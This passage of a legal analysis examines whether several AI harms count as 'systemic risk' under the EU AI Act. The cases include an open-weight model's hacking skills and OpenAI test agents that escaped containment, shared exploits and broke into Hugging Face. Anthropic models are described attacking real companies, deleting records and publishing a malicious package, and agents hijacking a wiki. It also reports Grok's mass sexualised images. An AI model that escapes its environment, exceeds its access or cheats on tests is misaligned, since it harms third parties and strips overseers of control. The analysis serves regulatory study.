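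The knife example is a weaker objection to the access argument than it looks, because a knife doesn't meet the other requirements. It offers no advanced capability, and no single stabbing has a significant impact on the Union market. The access argument relies mostly on those two requirements to identify systemic risks, so not every crime committed with a model's help counts as one. A model that writes convincing threatening letters spreads that ability to millions of people, but it doesn't meet the capability requirement, because older models write such letters equally well.

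The clause would also still exclude some risks under the access argument. Suppose an employee of the provider designs the same pathogen with an internal model that the company never intends to sell. No other firm builds on that model, and access to it doesn't spread, so the provider could plausibly argue that the risk falls outside the definition. Yet the clause would be wrong to exclude this risk, because the outbreak would be just as bad as the one the subscriber caused.

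### Which argument the text supports

The text supports the access argument better, though the fit is imperfect. Of the three rows in the table, only this one gives the value chain a role in an attack with a weapon. It also fits the French version, in which the risk must be able to spread, and the recital's concern with lower barriers to entry for weapons. The provider's strongest point is that courts dislike readings that give words little effect. But if the harm itself had to pass from a developer to a software firm to its customers, no weapon would qualify, however many people it killed. A court would probably rather give the clause little effect than accept that result.

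It could also take a middle way, for instance by requiring that access actually reach many products or users before "at scale" is satisfied. That would give the words more force, but it would favour a provider like Alder's, which has few customers, and might leave out a dangerous model that only one attacker needed to reach. The phrase "can be propagated" also counts against requiring actual reach.

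Whether this scenario counts as a systemic risk under the Act matters little for signatories such as Anthropic, whose compliance framework for the Code already covers tests for weapons. For a provider that has not signed, it determines whether Article 55 requires such tests and whether the Commission could fine the provider for not running them.

The meaning of propagation also affects what a provider should assess. If it means the spread of disease, the assessment would concentrate on which pathogens are contagious and how far an outbreak might go. If it means the spread of access, the provider also has to check whether the biology filters still work in other companies' products that use its model. In the example, the provider would test the €20 assistant, or at least the interface its maker uses, as well as its own chat service.

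## A downloadable model with hacking skills

In the pathogen example, the model stayed on its provider's servers, so the provider could close the subscriber's account or tighten the filters for every product at once. The provider of an open-weight model gives up that control because anyone can download the model's parameters, or weights, and run it on their own machines. Propagation is therefore much easier to establish, but it is harder to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

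Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released a model of this kind, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. At first it was available only through Moonshot's own apps and programming interface. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This let others run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

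### What Moonshot cut and what remained

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

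It then measured the effect with an in-house test. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to turn the flaw into a working exploit, meaning one that lets it run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

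| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor from July 2026 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the extra training would have added 57 points to K3's score. The cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth. Maier welcomes the comparison, which developers rarely publish, but notes that 81 per cent is high for a model that anyone can download.

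The test covers only one part of an attack. A real attacker also has to find a victim and get from one machine to the next. American and British government testers tested K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the US models best at hacking reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. K3.1 Pro would presumably get further than K3.

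According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

### How the model spreads

Few people will run K3.1 Pro at home. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most users will therefore rent servers or use a hosting service, which runs the model and sells access to it. NVIDIA (2026), for example, offers K3 as a trial service.

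Earlier Kimi models also spread through other firms' products. According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work. The AI company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model of its own, so some of Kimi's abilities may have passed into that model without anyone copying Kimi's parameters.

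People can also modify the weights. Someone with suitable data could train back some of the skills that Moonshot removed, or train the model to stop refusing requests. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever does it would usually not count as the provider of the modified version.

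Moonshot can take the files off Hugging Face, but it can't delete the copies that others have made, see what people do with them, or update them with better safeguards. AsiaOne contrasts this with a hosted service, where the developer can do all of these things. The Commission's power to order a recall would achieve little against a model already on thousands of other people's disks. Recital 112 of the Act describes early notification as especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release.

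### How the Act would classify it

A provider places a model on the EU market by first supplying it there in the course of business, and Recital 97 mentions direct download as one way of doing so. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announces the model for Kimi.ai, two of the company's other products and its API, and people in the EU can download files from Hugging Face. NVIDIA lists its K3 service's coverage as "Global". So Moonshot very probably offers K3.1 Pro in the EU. Some developers' licences exclude Europe. If Moonshot's licence clearly did so, the guidelines would treat a firm that built the model into a product for the European market as its provider, with a provider's duties for a model it had not trained.

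Moonshot's announcement gives no figure for training compute, but a common rule of thumb allows a rough estimate: six operations for each parameter in use, for each token (word fragment) of training data. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, so training on 16 trillion tokens would reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a much smaller 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the same amount of data, K3 would have come within a few per cent of the threshold. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, and Recital 111 counts the compute from both stages. The presumption of high-impact capabilities therefore very probably applies.

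Classification as a systemic-risk model removes the exemptions that the Act gives to open-source models. These exempt providers from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for firms that build on the model (Article 53). They also exempt providers based outside the Union from appointing a representative inside it (Article 54). The representative matters most for a company in Beijing, because the AI Office would otherwise have nobody in the Union to deal with.

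Moonshot may not have qualified for the exemptions in any case. Under the guidelines, a licence is not open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial agreements. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot and larger products to display its branding. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, classification mainly adds the four duties in Article 55.

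### What the Code expects of open releases

Moonshot had not signed the Code as of August 2025, but the Code is still the best guide to what the Commission considers adequate. The Code does not forbid open releases. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be robust against people who try to break them, including by further training, and to take the provider's release strategy into account.

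The Code's examples of safeguards include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filters off. Moonshot's removal of training data is one of the few safeguards that remain when someone downloads the weights. The Code's examples also include staged access, such as not publishing the parameters at first. Moonshot waited 12 days to publish them, which is not much time for outsiders to find problems.

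The Code lists the release strategy again among the sources of systemic risk, along with the "offence-defence balance", which covers the number, capacity and motivation of possible attackers. Anyone who can pay for a server can use an open model for an attack, whereas using a closed one requires getting an account and getting past its safeguards. Defenders gain too, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A provider following the Code would have to weigh both effects.

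The rules on security are looser for open models. Signatories must protect a model's parameters against theft only until they publish or delete them, which makes sense because anyone can download published parameters. A closed model is also exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. A strong open release can therefore end the Code's security duties for weaker closed models, although the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 has no such exception. The exemption seems reasonable for a model that is worse at everything, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a model that is weaker overall but better at, for example, biology.

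### What Britain's cyber agency reported

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post on attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks across several sectors since September. The NCSC attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to other companies' models. The same kind of software was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

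The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already have obtained. The agents were faster and cheaper than people, searched more thoroughly and learned at once from their failures. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

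K3.1 Pro came out in late October, so it cannot have started this rise. The attackers who used open models in September were using weaker ones.

### Spread that fits the definition

The impact condition should be easy to meet, since attacks on hospitals, banks or power companies harm public security. The damage from many modest break-ins can also add up, but the Code's compulsory entry on cyber offence covers only large-scale sophisticated attacks. The attacks in the NCSC's post may be numerous enough to count as large-scale, but they do not sound especially sophisticated.

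The model clearly spreads at scale, along with its hacking skills. Each copy contains the whole capability and keeps working whatever the provider later decides. In the pathogen case, only access to the model's help spread, so it took some argument to show that this counted as propagation. The route from Moonshot to a hosting service, a software firm and that firm's customers is a value chain in the ordinary sense. A criminal who downloads the weights directly is at the end of a very short value chain. Access through an illegal reseller fits that description less well, because it involves no authorised step between provider and user.

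A provider could still cite the German text, which requires that the impacts be able to spread across the entire value chain, and argue that a hacked hospital is not part of any chain that starts with Moonshot. But the reply that impacts could arise from every copy and every product is stronger here than in the earlier cases.

### A weaker model that does more harm

Specificity is the difficult question, because the most advanced models are not necessarily the most widely available. The level reading requires the most advanced models to pose markedly more of the risk than other models do.

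Suppose 1,000 criminals each want to break into one company. A closed model at the frontier would succeed in 95 per cent of cases, but its provider's filters and account checks stop all but 20 of the criminals, so 19 succeed. An open model some months behind would succeed in only 81 per cent of cases, but all 1,000 criminals can use it, so 810 succeed. The weaker model therefore leads to more than forty times as many break-ins. These figures are invented, but the open model would still do more damage if the closed model's safeguards were reasonably effective. Yet the definition fits the open model worse, because most of the difference in damage comes from how its provider released it.

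K3.1 Pro itself is probably among the most advanced models. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That is more than seven points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks, it came first among open models and thirteenth overall. A provider that wanted to argue otherwise could cite the Agent Arena ranking and Moonshot's statement that the model trails older closed ones at hacking. The statement from the Code's chairs offers little help in drawing the line. Its examples of the most advanced models in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed.

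K3 is a harder case because its hacking skills never matched those of the most advanced models, yet anyone can download it. It scored 32.2 per cent overall in British and American tests, against an average of 76.2 for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3.1 Pro will be in the same position once the most advanced models have improved further, and its copies will still be in use. That may not take long, although open models are catching up quickly too. As recently as the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one demanding hacking benchmark, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

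Moonshot and DeepSeek could also each cite the other's open model to argue that their own adds nothing. As with help for weapon-makers, that argument fails if both models are among the most advanced.

Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies" among the factors that influence systemic risk, which offers a way to include widely available models. One could argue that a risk is still specific to advanced capabilities if the harm requires those capabilities and open release only multiplies it. This argument works for K3.1 Pro, which can do things that few models could do a year ago, but not for a model whose skills have become ordinary.

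The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model that criminals use widely is a natural candidate. But the reach criteria in Annex XIII are based on registered users, and people can download the weights without registering with Moonshot. The Commission would have to rely on other evidence, such as download figures and hacking benchmarks, which its overall assessment allows.

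As with Birch, the invented model with 8 million users, the provider could accept the heavier duties that come with designation and still deny that hacking by ordinary criminals was among the risks it had to assess. Because the Commission can designate an open model for its impact only after people have started to use it, designation would mainly affect Moonshot's hosted service and next release.

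## AI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test

In the previous two cases, people chose to do harm and models helped them. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, and no person had chosen the target. The failure began inside one company, which raises the question of whether Article 3(65) covers this kind of harm.

The target was Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot later published its model weights. It hosts over a million open-source models, according to MLex's *OpenAI says model hacked Hugging Face in 'unprecedented' cyber-testing incident*, and many developers build on what they download from it.

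### What the agents reached

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret answer as proof. OpenAI reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, programs that take long series of actions without a person approving each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

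The agents found a way out of their isolated environment and onto the internet, and shared it with one another. By 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had access to 41 production servers, production credentials and four private code repositories, and full control of at least one machine. Much of this took 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

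The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most agents already had the correct answer by then, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the grading software also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

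Outside Hugging Face, one agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that agents had entered four accounts on four other services and used two of them to support the attack. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and alerted the authorities, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. A team at OpenAI had already seen models reach the internet in late May, and on-call staff who received another alert on 27 June had decided that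 the evaluation could continue.

### How Anthropic's incidents differed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

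| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software registry; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database |
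| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

These models did not have to escape their test environment to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the test machines connected. The models were told that they had no connection. Each incident involved one copy of a model working alone, whereas OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries and divided up the work. In the first three incidents, Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws.

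In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence that the internet was real, and that they acted recklessly to complete the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

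The change of explanation matters for the definition because a reckless tendency is part of the model and is present wherever the model is used, whereas a wrong network setting affects one test environment.

Meta also disclosed that a model had entered real systems during testing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for this test.

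### Capability and impact

The OpenAI incident probably passes the specificity test. The agents found new flaws in two companies' systems and combined them over several days, which models well behind the frontier could hardly have done. That should be enough on the level reading.

Anthropic's incidents are less clear. No single step required much skill, but some runs lasted 34 hours, and an older model might have stopped early or lost track of the task. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. A provider could argue from these results that the risk falls as models improve, and so cannot be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

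That argument leaves out severity. Suppose an older model oversteps in eight tests out of ten and does €10,000 of damage each time, while a newer one oversteps in three out of ten and does €1 million of damage each time. In this invented example, the average damage per test rises from €8,000 to €300,000. A model that misbehaves less often can still carry more risk if it can do much more damage when it does.

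The July incident itself hardly affected the Union market. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the agents took limited private data from Hugging Face. But Article 55 obliges providers to assess risks, including reasonably foreseeable ones, and the agents could have done far more damage with the same access if they had been deleting or altering files instead of looking for test answers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The provider would have more room to argue about the Union element than about impact, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level" and the Commission is still asking where in the EU the incidents had effects.

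### What spread, and along which route

The agents' access spread from OpenAI's test environment to a customer's application on Modal, then to Hugging Face, and then deeper into OpenAI's own network. Some break-ins gave the agents the means for later ones, which resembles the chain of failing banks in financial law. Discoveries also spread from agent to agent. But the access reached only a handful of organisations, and it reached them over the internet, not because they had bought or used the research model.

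One could stretch the value chain to include some of them. The Act leaves the term undefined, and businesses usually count both suppliers and customers. Recital 88, which deals with high-risk systems, mentions firms that supply tools and services for testing and evaluating models among the parties along the AI value chain. On that view Irregular belongs to Anthropic's value chain, and Hugging Face, which stored private data for the benchmark, might just belong to OpenAI's. Even so, a break-in at one or two suppliers is not propagation "at scale".

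The possible effects on Hugging Face's users are a better candidate. Suppose an agent with the same access had altered a popular model, 5,000 developers had downloaded it before anyone noticed, and their products had 2 million users. The harm would pass from a host to software firms and then to their customers. This seems to be what the clause requires, even in the German text, where the impacts themselves must be able to spread. However, the value chain would be that of the altered model, which another developer made. OpenAI's research model would cause the harm without ever entering that chain. Article 3(65) refers to "the value chain" and not to the model's own, so the wording allows this, though the drafters probably did not consider it.

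The Mythos 5 incident came closer to this in practice. The malicious package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 systems whose owners had no connection with the test. It could have reached many more if it had stayed up for a month.

However, this argument oddly makes the legal status of a loss of control depend on which company the agents attack. An attack on a model host or a software registry could propagate, while an equally serious attack on a hospital might not.

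The copying reading avoids that result for models on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 all became commercial models. If one of them tends to overstep its limits when a task seems impossible, every product built on it could inherit the tendency. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents. That makes the risk smaller, but it can still spread down the value chain. The copying reading doesn't avoid the result for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

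### Whether an unreleased model has a value chain

OpenAI's research model had no customers and was never intended for any. After the incident, the company deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. If the risk must be able to spread with the model, as the French text suggests, the risk from this model did not meet that requirement.

A model that its developer plans to sell is different, because a launch planned for next month makes it easy to foresee that the risk can spread. Article 55's mention of a model's development would also mean little if no risk could exist before the first sale. A developer therefore has good reason to treat a planned value chain as enough.

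The same reasoning might extend to a research model through its successors. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that this may have contributed to their behaviour in the test. If a company uses the same training methods for its next product, the tendency could reach customers even if the research model is never released. But the risk to assess would then be that of the next product, and the research model would only be evidence of it.

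### The research exemption and its limits

A lawyer for OpenAI might not need to discuss propagation, because Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before they reach the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk of general-purpose models, so an unreleased research model would have no systemic risk in the Act's sense, whatever it did.

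In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they sell it. In aviation, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as flights by certified aircraft.

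The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. Nobody at OpenAI planned to gather data on Hugging Face's servers, so the incident fits that definition poorly. A court might still consider the purpose of the exemption. Exempting contained experiments makes sense because they affect nobody outside, but this test affected Hugging Face.

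The opposing argument is that a provider's duties apply throughout a model's life. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a systemic-risk model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and take appropriate measures along its entire lifecycle. Recital 115 covers serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training. The duty to notify the Commission can begin even before training starts, so at least part of Chapter V clearly applies before release.

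These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the incidents involved models at different stages. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it doesn't cover tests of Sol after its release. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also became products, but their incidents happened in the kind of evaluations Anthropic runs before release. The lifecycle argument is strong for these two models, because a duty to assess a model's risks before release is hard to reconcile with a rule that exempts what happens during the assessment.

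The exemption looks strong for OpenAI's research model, because a model that never reaches the market may never trigger the duties. The duties might still apply if the research model shared a pre-training run with a released one. The guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, so the two would arguably count as the same model. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't establish whether they share a pre-training run.

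Under Recital 97, a provider's duties should not apply to its own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if the rights of natural persons are not affected. If the private data on Hugging Face included personal data, OpenAI could have trouble meeting the last condition.

### Whether the incident was reportable

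OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was a serious incident, which the Act defines by its consequences. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) does not include breaking into a company among its results, however skilfully the agents do it. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and disruption counts only if it is irreversible and affects critical infrastructure, which would be hard to show here. The incident could still qualify as harm to property if stolen code and compromised servers count as serious harm, or as a breach of data-protection law if personal data was involved. The Opus 4.7 incident attracted much less attention but fits the definition more easily, because the model downloaded user data and deleted records.

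*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason may be that this incident involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Without it, only an unreleased model would have been involved, and OpenAI could have relied on the exemption as Küsters describes. A legal duty that depends on whether a second model was involved is a fragile basis for oversight. OpenAI told the AI Office what had happened, so nobody had to test whether the duty applied.

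In a second incident, in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither deadline clearly applies to agents that escape human direction without breaking anything.

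So the reporting rules may not cover a loss of control that does no damage, and the definition of systemic risk may not cover one that does great damage in a single place, though people worry about both.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in late August. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

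The Commission's tone sharpened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about remedies. The warning mentioned earlier, that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, came a few days later.

Virkkunen then promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, citing agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on what it calls "loss of control" incidents. The same day, Virkkunen described the existing rules as perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). Some lawmakers and legal experts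 had been asking since the summer whether the Act needed updating to cover models still in testing.

On 14 October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. Lawyers quoted at the time doubted that the Act covered this kind of testing.

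By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

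On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

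### Which charges would need the definition

None of the official remarks above relies on the definition of systemic risk. Virkkunen and Regnier spoke of security, monitoring and incident reports, and the Commission's page on its scientific panel refers to loss of control. Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, do use the phrase in an open letter to EU leaders, arguing that the year had brought a "seismic shift" in systemic risk. Their use of the term is political, and the letter's signatories do not speak for the Commission.

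The officials may not have needed the definition yet. Whether they need it later depends on what they accuse the companies of.

| Possible charge | Must the Commission show a systemic risk? | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to assess and mitigate risks | yes | whether the risk could propagate, and whether the research exemption applies |
| Late or missing incident report | no | whether the harm was serious, and whether a released model caused it |
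| Inadequate cybersecurity | no | whether the duty covers test environments and research models |
| Incomplete answers to an information request | no | what the companies left out |

The last three charges still apply only to providers of general-purpose models, and the second and third only to providers of systemic-risk models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly dispute that their main products qualify. The cybersecurity charge seems particularly suitable, because agents reading 956 of their own developer's secrets is good evidence of weak security, and the Commission would not have to explain how anything propagated.

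Timing could also limit a fine. The break-in happened in July and the power to fine providers began on 2 August, so a company might object to a penalty for conduct that ended before then. The Commission could avoid this objection by focusing on failures that continued into August, such as leaving a risk assessment out of date.

Bloomberg's sources, however, described a failure of risk assessment, which is the charge that depends on the definition of systemic risk. Both companies signed the Code, which requires them always to assess loss of control, so they would find it awkward to deny that the risk is systemic. If they did, the Commission's safest course would be to base its case on GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The same tendencies could reach customers through those models, whereas the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers.

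## Harm spread widely by ordinary capabilities

OpenAI's research model had rare hacking skills but no customers. Other harms arise when a model does something that older models could also do, but does it for millions of people or inside hundreds of products. These harms fit the definition's wording on propagation fairly easily, but it is harder to show that they are "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

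The most prominent recent example was Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and it posts the result for anyone to see. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Grok's picture-editing tools arrived in late December 2025. Within days, large numbers of users were asking it to undress real women and children in photos.

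### How many images Grok posted

The surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The Times, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the AI-content detection company Copyleaks each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

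| Who | What they counted | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | sexualised images of women, 31 December to 8 January | AI models sorted 525,000 images and reporters checked a selection | at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear, 29 December to 8 January | random sample of 20,000 images, scaled up | about 3 million of 4.6 million |
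| Copyleaks | non-consensual sexualised images, 31 December | observed a stream of images | about one a minute |

The Times figure works out at about 139 images a minute, more than a hundred times the Copyleaks rate reported in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The two probably differ so much because Copyleaks looked only at the first day of the surge and only at the output it could observe. It also called its estimate conservative. The Times and CCDH sorted images by what they showed, which doesn't establish whether the people in them consented, so their totals count sexualised images, most but not necessarily all of them non-consensual.

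CCDH's figure for children is the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. The true number could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, treating a middle estimate as a minimum. Some of the images may also not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

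By any of the larger estimates, this was far more than earlier sites had hosted. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X limited the tool to paying users on 8 January. A week later it barred its Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that Grok was only part of the problem on X.

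### The EU's response

Investigations of X began almost immediately under the DSA and the EU's data-protection law. The DSA suits the case well because its categories of systemic risk include illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. X would find this hard to dispute for Grok's public account, which posts on X, but easier for Grok's separate website.

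The Commission's investigation still had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. In July the EU accepted corrective measures from X in a different case, which had led to a €120 million fine in late 2025 (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

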